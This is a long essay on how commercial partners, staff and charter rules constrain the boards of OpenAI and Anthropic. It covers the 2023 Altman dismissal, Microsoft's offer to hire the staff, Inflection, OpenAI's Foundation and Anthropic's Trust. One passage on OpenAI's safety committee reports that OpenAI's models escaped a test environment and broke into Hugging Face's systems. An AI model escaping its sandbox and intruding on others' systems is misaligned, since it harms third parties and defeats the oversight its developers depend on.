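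Indirect pressure is also harder to detect than a threat. A manager who shortens a test because of next quarter's payments can sincerely call it a product decision, and a regulator would find no letter or phone call. It is therefore difficult to say how much such pressure has already affected safety decisions at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus understated Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But he also concluded from it that Anthropic would slow the development of frontier models only together with the rest of the industry. Fear of losing to rivals could explain that position even if the payments Anthropic owes played no part.

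### What holds partners back

Anthropic's partners compete with one another, which weakens each one's leverage over the company. The three cloud minimums make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised for computing and infrastructure, and Google's, the largest, is under 14%. If one partner tried to extract a safety concession, Anthropic could shift new work to the others. But this works only if the others do not share the demand. All of them gain from selling a popular new model, so they may all want an early release, even if they never discuss it.

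Switching suppliers also takes time. The FTC staff noted, in the part of the report that Ferguson told readers to skip, that some software written for one company's chips does not run on another's. OpenAI's public code suggested that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first deal. A supplier may be able to replace the lab more easily. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that it risked little by building capacity for its partner, because it could resell that capacity or use it itself.

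The partners' shareholdings probably restrain them more than the cloud contracts do. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of Anthropic's promised spending equals about 4.1% of revenue at Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. These companies could manage without Anthropic as a customer, though Microsoft depends more on OpenAI. But at the offering price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

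Suppose a six-month delay would reduce Anthropic's value by 5%, while losing Amazon's computing power would halve it. Amazon would lose about $8 billion on its shares by accepting the delay and about $80 billion by cutting the lab off, so a threat to cut it off would not be believable. But the $8 billion loss would still give Amazon a reason to want the model released sooner, so it may push harder through advice, allocation of new chips and other means that cost it little. A partner without shares would have less reason to push for an early release, but also less reason to avoid cutting the lab off.

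Anthropic's finances are the best evidence that it could resist pressure from a partner. In September, before it sold any shares to the public, its cash and short-term investments were nearly twice what it owed suppliers over the next twelve months. Mowshowitz also counted $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could hold back a finished model for half a year, lose the $11 billion of sales in the example above and still pay everybody.

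A lasting slowdown would be much harder to afford. Total commitments of $895.4 billion are about four times the September reserves and the public offering combined, and Anthropic signed them expecting its revenue to keep growing fast. If it decided to grow at half that pace for five years so that safety research could keep up, it could end the SpaceXAI deal, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft would not have to reduce their minimums. Anthropic would have to ask them for easier terms, and they could ask for something in return.

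## When a partner offers to hire the whole staff

A lab's board has authority over the company, but its employees can leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost any agreement that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. If most of a lab's staff move to its partner, the directors keep all their legal powers over a company that can no longer train models. The partner needs jobs, money and chips to offer the staff, but it doesn't need a vote.

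Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board agreed to reinstate him within five days of the dismissal. Four months later, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller lab, Inflection.

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from a lawsuit in which its co-founder Elon Musk accused it of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft. The trial produced sworn testimony from most of the people involved (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The record is slanted in places, because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits and some witnesses own OpenAI shares worth billions.

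### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and stressed that its independent directors held no equity. One of them, Tasha McCauley, testified that she had expected the structure to resist pressure from investors. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had "zero voting rights", one of its executives said in testimony reported by GeekWire. Microsoft could veto some major decisions, such as a merger or a change of corporate structure, but the board did not consult it about dismissing Altman.

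The case against Altman came largely from two of his senior colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had considered removing him for at least a year and was waiting for a board on which Altman's friends were not the majority. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people named in them.

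Helen Toner, another independent director, testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight and manipulated its processes. Some of the directors' complaints concerned safety, including an early test of GPT-4 in India and whether models had gone through a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. But Murati called her own concerns "completely management related", according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The crisis therefore tested whether the board could control its chief executive, which it would have to do to enforce any safety decision he opposed.

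### Five days in November

Four directors, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, November 16. They told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive. She told Microsoft on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. The public announcement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chairman, and he resigned within hours. By the weekend, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was writing to colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit.

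On Saturday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and an average of about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, though senior staff probably accounted for much of the total.

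Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge, and that the other directors were much more open to it than he was. Toner publicly disputed this, according to Marketing AI Institute. The merger talks ended almost immediately.

On Sunday, talks about bringing Altman back failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues could join Microsoft.

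On Monday, the employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to ABC13. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that 747 of the company's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day.

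Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Larry Summers. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and the new directors commissioned a law firm to investigate the affair. But when the investigation ended in March 2024, the new board backed Altman and restored him as a director. The old board passed the use test because it had used its power against commercial interest, but it failed the durability test in less than a week.

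### What Microsoft's offer changed

Toner gave the most direct evidence of the effect of Microsoft's offer. She testified that it "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She was one of the directors who lost, so she had some reason to blame Microsoft, but the mechanism she described is plausible.

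Employees who threaten to quit separately face different prospects, and each has to wonder whether the others will follow. Microsoft offered all of OpenAI's staff the same employer, boss and roughly the same pay. It also had the supercomputers that OpenAI used and a licence to OpenAI's models. Altman and Brockman had considered founding a new company, but SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* estimated at the time that this would have set them back more than a year. At Microsoft they could have resumed much of their work quickly.

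The offer probably also weakened the board's last resort of letting the company fail. Sutskever recalled OpenAI's executives telling the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission. That position makes sense if the staff would scatter and the work slow down, but if they moved together to Microsoft, the same work would continue without a nonprofit board overseeing it.

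Suppose the directors valued an intact OpenAI without Altman at 100, his return at 60, and the staff scattering among rivals at 50. If they thought the staff equally likely to stay or go, holding out was worth 75 on average, so they should have held out. Now suppose that staff who left would all go to Microsoft, an outcome the directors valued at zero. Holding out was then worth only 50, so they should have given in, even if the offer had not made anyone more likely to leave. These invented numbers show how an offer can make directors give in even if they do not care whether their company survives.

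### What Microsoft did not cause

Researchers began resigning on Friday night, before Microsoft offered to hire the staff. Investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back and exploring legal action against the board. Staff who wanted to leave had other options, as Salesforce's chief executive offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join Inflection. Nadella testified that he had acted partly to stop people from going to Google or Musk's xAI, saying "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

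The employees had their own financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares, mostly from staff, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet sent the money and that the deal would almost certainly not go ahead without Altman. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the deal was going ahead again as soon as he returned.

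Many employees apparently did not want to work for Microsoft. Best of AI, summarising a Business Insider report, described their threat to move there as largely a bluff, with some people feeling pressed to sign. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted it would. On this account, most of the staff wanted OpenAI back as it was, and Microsoft's offer made their threat believable even though they did not want to carry it out.

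Loyalty to Altman is harder to measure because employees' financial interests favored the same choice. Altman and Brockman were also campaigning. McCauley testified to reports that the two men were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported.

The board made this worse by not explaining why it had dismissed Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors to explain the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless he saw evidence of wrongdoing. Nadella also complained that he never got a clear reason. Sutskever has since said that the board rushed because it was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

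The directors had expected Murati to vouch for the decision, since her complaints had done much to prompt it. She would not do so publicly, and by Sunday night she was texting Altman that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If the board had interviewed witnesses first and been able to tell the staff what it had found, it might at least have divided the staff.

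The board might well have lost even without Microsoft's involvement. It had a weak public case, almost no allies among the managers, and a staff whose savings depended on a quick settlement. But Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and on Monday evening they were still ready to test the staff's threat to resign. Sutskever changed sides because he feared for the company's survival. Microsoft's offer made that fear more reasonable and seems the most likely reason the remaining directors settled on Tuesday instead of waiting to see who would leave.

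### Choosing the new directors

Microsoft also had a say in who would replace them. On the Tuesday, Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about candidates by text. The group discussed 14 possible directors, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he objected to their ties with Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

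Microsoft's influence had limits. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. But those directors had just lost to a staff revolt that Microsoft was backing, so they were in a poor position to reject names that Altman and Microsoft had agreed on.

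None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety. Asked why, he said he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to make sure it "doesn't blow up", according to GeekWire. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Nadella's objections concerned competitors, and nobody has produced a message in which Microsoft tried to keep safety experts off the board, but the effect on the board's expertise was much the same as if it had.

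### Inflection

Suleyman had left Google in 2022 to found Inflection with Karén Simonyan, another former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company was a public benefit corporation and ran a chatbot called Pi. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and securing their models.

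In March 2024, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees moved to Microsoft, where Suleyman took charge of a new consumer AI division. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, most of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors reportedly got back somewhat more than they had invested.

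Inflection's founders wanted to leave, so there was no dispute over their departure. If the directors had objected, they could have refused the licence and the waiver, but they could not have made anyone stay. The money gave the directors a good reason to agree. Hoffman had an interest on both sides, as a founder of Inflection and a director of Microsoft.

Inflection kept its public benefit purpose, but the researchers went to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation without one. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses and stopped competing to build the most capable models. Its safety commitments remained on paper but applied to much less work. Microsoft had given the White House the same commitments, so they still covered the researchers' work after the move. But the researchers no longer worked under a board with a legal duty to weigh the public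 interest.

Inflection's shareholders had a way to get their money out, but nobody had the job of protecting its mission. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the hiring and licence together amounted to a merger, then cleared it because it saw no serious harm to competition. It had no power over what happened to Inflection's mission.

### Whether the threat would work now

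The same offer would cost far more today. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate was about 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. Luciano-Adams put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, and 29% of that is nearly $250 billion, or about eight months of Microsoft's revenue. For Anthropic at its offering price, the same share would be about $440 billion. These are crude estimates because the proportion of unvested shares will have changed.

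Employees also have more to lose if their company collapses. Brockman said at the trial that his OpenAI shares were worth around $30 billion, and a new employer would have to pay a great deal to replace vested shares of that size. Large holdings make a threatened mass departure less believable, but they also give staff a stronger motive to press a board to back down. Anthropic's employees can see how a boardroom fight affects the company's share price within minutes.

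But a partner could hire only the few hundred people who know how to train the next model. They may matter more to a lab's future than thousands of sales and support staff, and Microsoft could afford to match their pay.

Microsoft is still better placed to hire OpenAI's staff than Amazon or Google is to hire Anthropic's, because its licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032. Amazon and Google are not known to hold any right to keep developing Claude if Anthropic fails, so researchers who moved would have to start again or work on their new employer's models. Hiring the staff would also damage the two companies' large shareholdings in Anthropic. This restrains them less than it seems to, because Microsoft also had a large investment in OpenAI when it made its offer. Nadella preferred that Altman return to OpenAI, and made the offer partly to protect that investment.

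After Inflection, a partner would also have to expect competition authorities to treat a mass hiring as a merger. A review could take months, which would somewhat weaken a threat that depends on moving hundreds of people within a week. But regulators would find it harder to stop employees from resigning one by one and taking jobs wherever they liked.

A partner would probably find it harder now to hire the whole staff of OpenAI or Anthropic than Microsoft would have in 2023. Staff as united as OpenAI's were then could still force out a board without a partner's help. The best protection for directors may be to explain a dismissal well enough that the staff divide over it. This takes no money, but the directors need to have gathered the evidence first.

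### What an owner would have done

If Microsoft had owned OpenAI, it could have replaced the four directors on Friday afternoon and reinstated Altman the same day, without needing the $25 billion. The directors would probably not have acted without asking Nadella, since directors of a wholly owned company must serve its parent. Nadella testified that the board's explanation did not convince him and that he suspected "jealousy" or miscommunication, so he would presumably have kept Altman.

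The result would have been similar if OpenAI had been acquired, but the board would have achieved less. The partnership let four directors, three of whom held no equity in OpenAI, dismiss its chief executive without permission, and their successors had to commission an investigation. An owner could have settled the matter in private.

An owner that agreed with OpenAI's directors might have made Altman's dismissal last. It would have controlled the pay, the chips and the models, and no partner with a licence would have been ready to hire the staff. When Google replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August 2026, employees were uneasy, but there were no reports of a mass threat to resign. That change was milder because he stayed on as chairman, but Google also had much stronger means of keeping its staff than OpenAI's nonprofit did.

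Staff can also threaten to leave an acquired lab, but the threat may be weaker, so ownership may protect safety less well than it first appears. DeepMind researchers who objected to a reckless release could leave for a rival, but Gemini would stay with Google. OpenAI's employees had a stronger threat in 2023 because Microsoft, which they threatened to join, could already run OpenAI's models. They used it to restore a chief executive. Employees of a partnered lab could in principle use the same threat to defend a safety decision, but only if the partner wanted the same thing.

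## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards are protected now

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 lost the dispute because OpenAI's employees could leave, which no charter can prevent. But a charter can determine who may lawfully remove a cautious board, and both labs have since rewritten their charters. OpenAI did so in October 2025, after negotiating with two state attorneys general, and Anthropic in autumn 2026, as it prepared to go public.

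Each lab now relies on a separate body that holds a special class of stock and uses it to choose directors. At OpenAI, a charity appoints the whole board. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders control the election of the other three.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's restructured business is now OpenAI Group, and its nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI agreed to the main terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N stock, and while it does, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission, issue more Class N stock or create a new kind of share that votes on directors.

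The Foundation can appoint and remove directors, but the memorandum describes only its power to appoint them as "sole". The memorandum also exempts Class B stock from the rule on new voting shares, which suggests that Class B carries some vote on directors. Other stockholders may therefore be able to remove a director, but they could not choose the replacement.

When OpenAI's restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft's stake gives it no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI could not give Microsoft a vote on directors later without the Foundation's approval. The board that OpenAI announced included no Microsoft executives, though it did include Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Satya Nadella had suggested in 2023.

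The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock at any time, but it must first give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice. It must give the same notice before agreeing to a change of control or a new mission. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan, but the memorandum gives the state no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

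### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards on a model, up to halting its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an approval right over safety and security matters. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

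The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The best counterevidence so far is Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. These requests count as use of the committee's power, but because they met no resistance, they are little evidence of what would happen if the company refused.

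Not For Private Gain, the group that campaigned against the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. It found that OpenAI had published neither the contract behind the approval right nor its definition of "safety and security". The group had noted earlier that the attorneys general counted all of the committee's own decisions as safety matters. The doubt is therefore about decisions that OpenAI treats as purely commercial and never sends to the committee, which might include a contract with the Pentagon.

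The committee also depends on the company for information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier failures.

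The OpenAI Foundation directors who oversee the company are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them do so. The Foundation could probably change this itself, because the memorandum requires the company to lend it staff, models and research access free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

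The main change in 2026 was that the OpenAI Foundation appointed a new member, Paul Christiano, in September. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined the committee and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having a committee member who is willing to say this publicly is some evidence that the Foundation is not choosing only people who agree with management.

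### The same people on two boards

Christiano's appointment also met the restructuring's requirement that a second Foundation director stay off the company's board. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, sit on both boards, as critics complained in the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Two of the nine who joined in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

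When the Foundation's board reviews a decision by the company's board, most of its members are therefore reviewing a decision by a board they sit on. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance", and directors who attend the company's meetings learn more than outsiders would. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, considered the final terms much better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

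The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose more than $8 billion, about 200 times what it gave away that year. It will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Directors could sincerely see a high share price as good for the charity. The duty to consider only the mission should keep that argument out of safety decisions, but the people who apply that duty are mostly those same directors.

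OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract would remain in place after the sale. Cutting the Class N rights would require the 21-day notice to California.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic has had five classes of common stock since its public offering.

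| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
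| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The Class F share lets the founders keep control after giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. Without a majority, it is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days.

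Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's directors. Amazon's and Google's Class N stock has no vote. If either company sells that stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain a vote, but the founders can still outvote all Class A holders combined.

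Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cited data showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Trust, whose share never expires, is unusual.

### How firm the Trust's majority is

Under its first design, the Trust elected one of five directors, and its share was to grow to a majority over time or as the company raised money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). It now has four of the seven seats. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. They also get advance notice of certain major actions, such as a transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The route that outsiders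 can see is indirect, since the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against a plan, or replace them.

The technology executive Jay Kreps resigned from one of the Trust's four board seats in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. The board then had three directors the Trust had chosen (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter in force in early October, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. His side would therefore have won a three-to-three vote on, for example, whether to fund a long safety programme. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

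The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), described one of the four seats as a "designated" directorship. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E stock votes.

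If the employees rejected the Trust's candidate and the seat stayed empty, the Trust and the founders would have three directors each. The chief executive would then break ties if the old tie-break rule survived the public offering. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and they might do so through the designated seat. Much depends on who sits on the nominating committee, and Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that independent directors oversee nominations.

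In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to influence who ran the company. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on one board seat, which might let a similar dispute end without a walkout. Their interests would be similar to those of OpenAI's staff, though, because many own stock that a long safety delay could make less valuable.

### Could stockholders overrule the Trust?

The early criticism that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without its trustees' consent was based on Anthropic's own account. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it called this provision a "failsafe" for an experimental design. It expected the trustees and either the board or the stockholders to agree to most changes. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic gave no percentages.

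The charter that loops examined has no such clause, and it allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agree. Any surviving failsafe is therefore in a private contract. The Trust is also party to a voting agreement, separate from the trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote and could limit whom the trustees may choose as directors.

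The new share classes change who could use such a provision, assuming it counts general votes in the usual way. The public's shares carry 49.9% of those votes, so neither outside investors nor the founders can reach a supermajority alone. The founders would need about half of the public's votes to meet a 75% threshold and about 70% to meet an 85% threshold.

The critics were therefore right that stockholders could overrule the Trust, but Amazon and Google can't because they have no votes. The founders are the ones who could now start such a move, but they designed the Trust and may be the least likely to want it gone.

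The Trust could become less safe from investors after the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share lapses, because it will still elect most of the board. But the public's Class A stock would then carry all the general votes, and large investment funds could reach a supermajority without any founder's agreement. The founders together own about a tenth of the company and have promised to give most of that away. The Trust would still be fairly safe from investors if the supermajority threshold were 90%, but not if it were two-thirds. Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing the threshold.

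### A governance body or a safety body

Mowshowitz also argues that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees' backgrounds support this view, as none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was empty that month. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. Christiano, the one who had founded an alignment research organisation, now sits on OpenAI's committee.

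The directors the Trust has chosen are also business leaders. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company's chief executive is used to holding a product back until trials are complete, which may be more useful on a board than knowing how to train a model. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and few people have more experience making quick decisions about risks that experts disagree on.

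Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the Trust's job was to make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required the company to leave a decision about a dangerous model to the board.

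OpenAI's committee includes specialists who can stop a particular model, but its members answer to a board dominated by the company's own directors. Anthropic's trustees have no other role at the company and can replace most of the board, but they would need others to tell them if a model was dangerous. Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

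### What a new parent would have to undo

Google replaced the head of DeepMind in August 2026 without asking anyone outside the company. A company that bought OpenAI or Anthropic would have to remove several protections to have the same freedom.

| Protection | Who can change it now | What a parent would need after a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the Foundation appoints all directors | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | The Foundation's agreement to give up its Class N stock |
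| OpenAI: the committee can halt a release | The Foundation and the company together | The Foundation's agreement to end the contract |
| OpenAI: only the mission counts in safety decisions | Whoever can amend the company's charter | Its own directors, and a way around the memorandum with California |
| Anthropic: the Trust elects four directors | The trustees with the board or the stockholders, or possibly a stockholder supermajority | The trustees' consent, or enough votes to use the failsafe |
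| Anthropic: the founders have 50.1% of general votes | The founders | A deal with the founders, or the departure of all but two |

A buyer could own every ordinary share in OpenAI and still be unable to appoint a director, so it would surely insist on buying the Class N stock, which carries that power. The Foundation would then decide on the sale and the protections in one vote, and nine of the directors voting also run the company being sold. California would have 21 days to review the plan and could sue if it thought the charity was giving up too much.

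If the Foundation sold the company but kept its stock and its contract, it could sue a parent that ignored the committee, because it is a separate organisation and a party to the contract. That would put it in a stronger position than the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who could not sue on that company's behalf.

The duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions is less secure. The memorandum lists changes to the company's mission among the steps that need the Foundation's approval, but not changes to the clause that contains this duty. A buyer that appointed its own directors might try to delete that clause. California could object that OpenAI had promised to include it, though no court has ruled on whether the promise would bind a buyer.

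The Trust's directors could vote against a sale of Anthropic, and the founders could block one in a stockholder vote. After a sale, the Trust would be much weaker. A parent with all the voting stock could meet any supermajority requirement alone, so if the failsafe survives in its 2023 form, the parent could use it the next day. The Class F share would not protect the company for long if the founders lost interest. Both of WhatsApp's founders left within about four years of its sale.

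Both labs are therefore well protected against an unwanted buyer. Their protections would do much less after a sale that their own leaders favoured, and DeepMind's founders sold willingly.

### A board that prefers speed

The rules described so far govern who chooses the directors, but they can't make those directors cautious. Even directors who face no pressure from a partner and don't care about profit may choose speed if they think a careful lab does the most good by staying ahead of careless ones. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that effective safety research depends on building frontier models. Mowshowitz read its 2026 prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

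OpenAI's duty to consider only the mission forbids directors from voting to release a model because the stock would rise, but it allows them to vote for release because a rival's model would be worse for humanity. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company's own directors would decide when that promise applies, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has given little sign of how it now regards the promise.

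The protections that stop a partner from removing a cautious board would also make a reckless board hard for anyone else to remove. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the Ben & Jerry's deal, Fried, who called it "an ill-considered arrangement" because the independent directors could do great damage to Unilever and were hard to remove. He was thinking of harm to a parent company, but an AI lab's board that is hard to remove could also harm the public. Anthropic's trustees could vote out a board that took too many risks, but its ordinary stockholders could not, and the trustees choose their own successors.

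OpenAI has somewhat more outside supervision than Anthropic. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. An official who thought the company was ignoring its mission could sue. But the case would be hard to win if the directors had considered the risks and honestly decided to go ahead, because courts seldom second-guess boards. Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, so no attorney general has a comparable agreement with it.

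## Who controls the safety team

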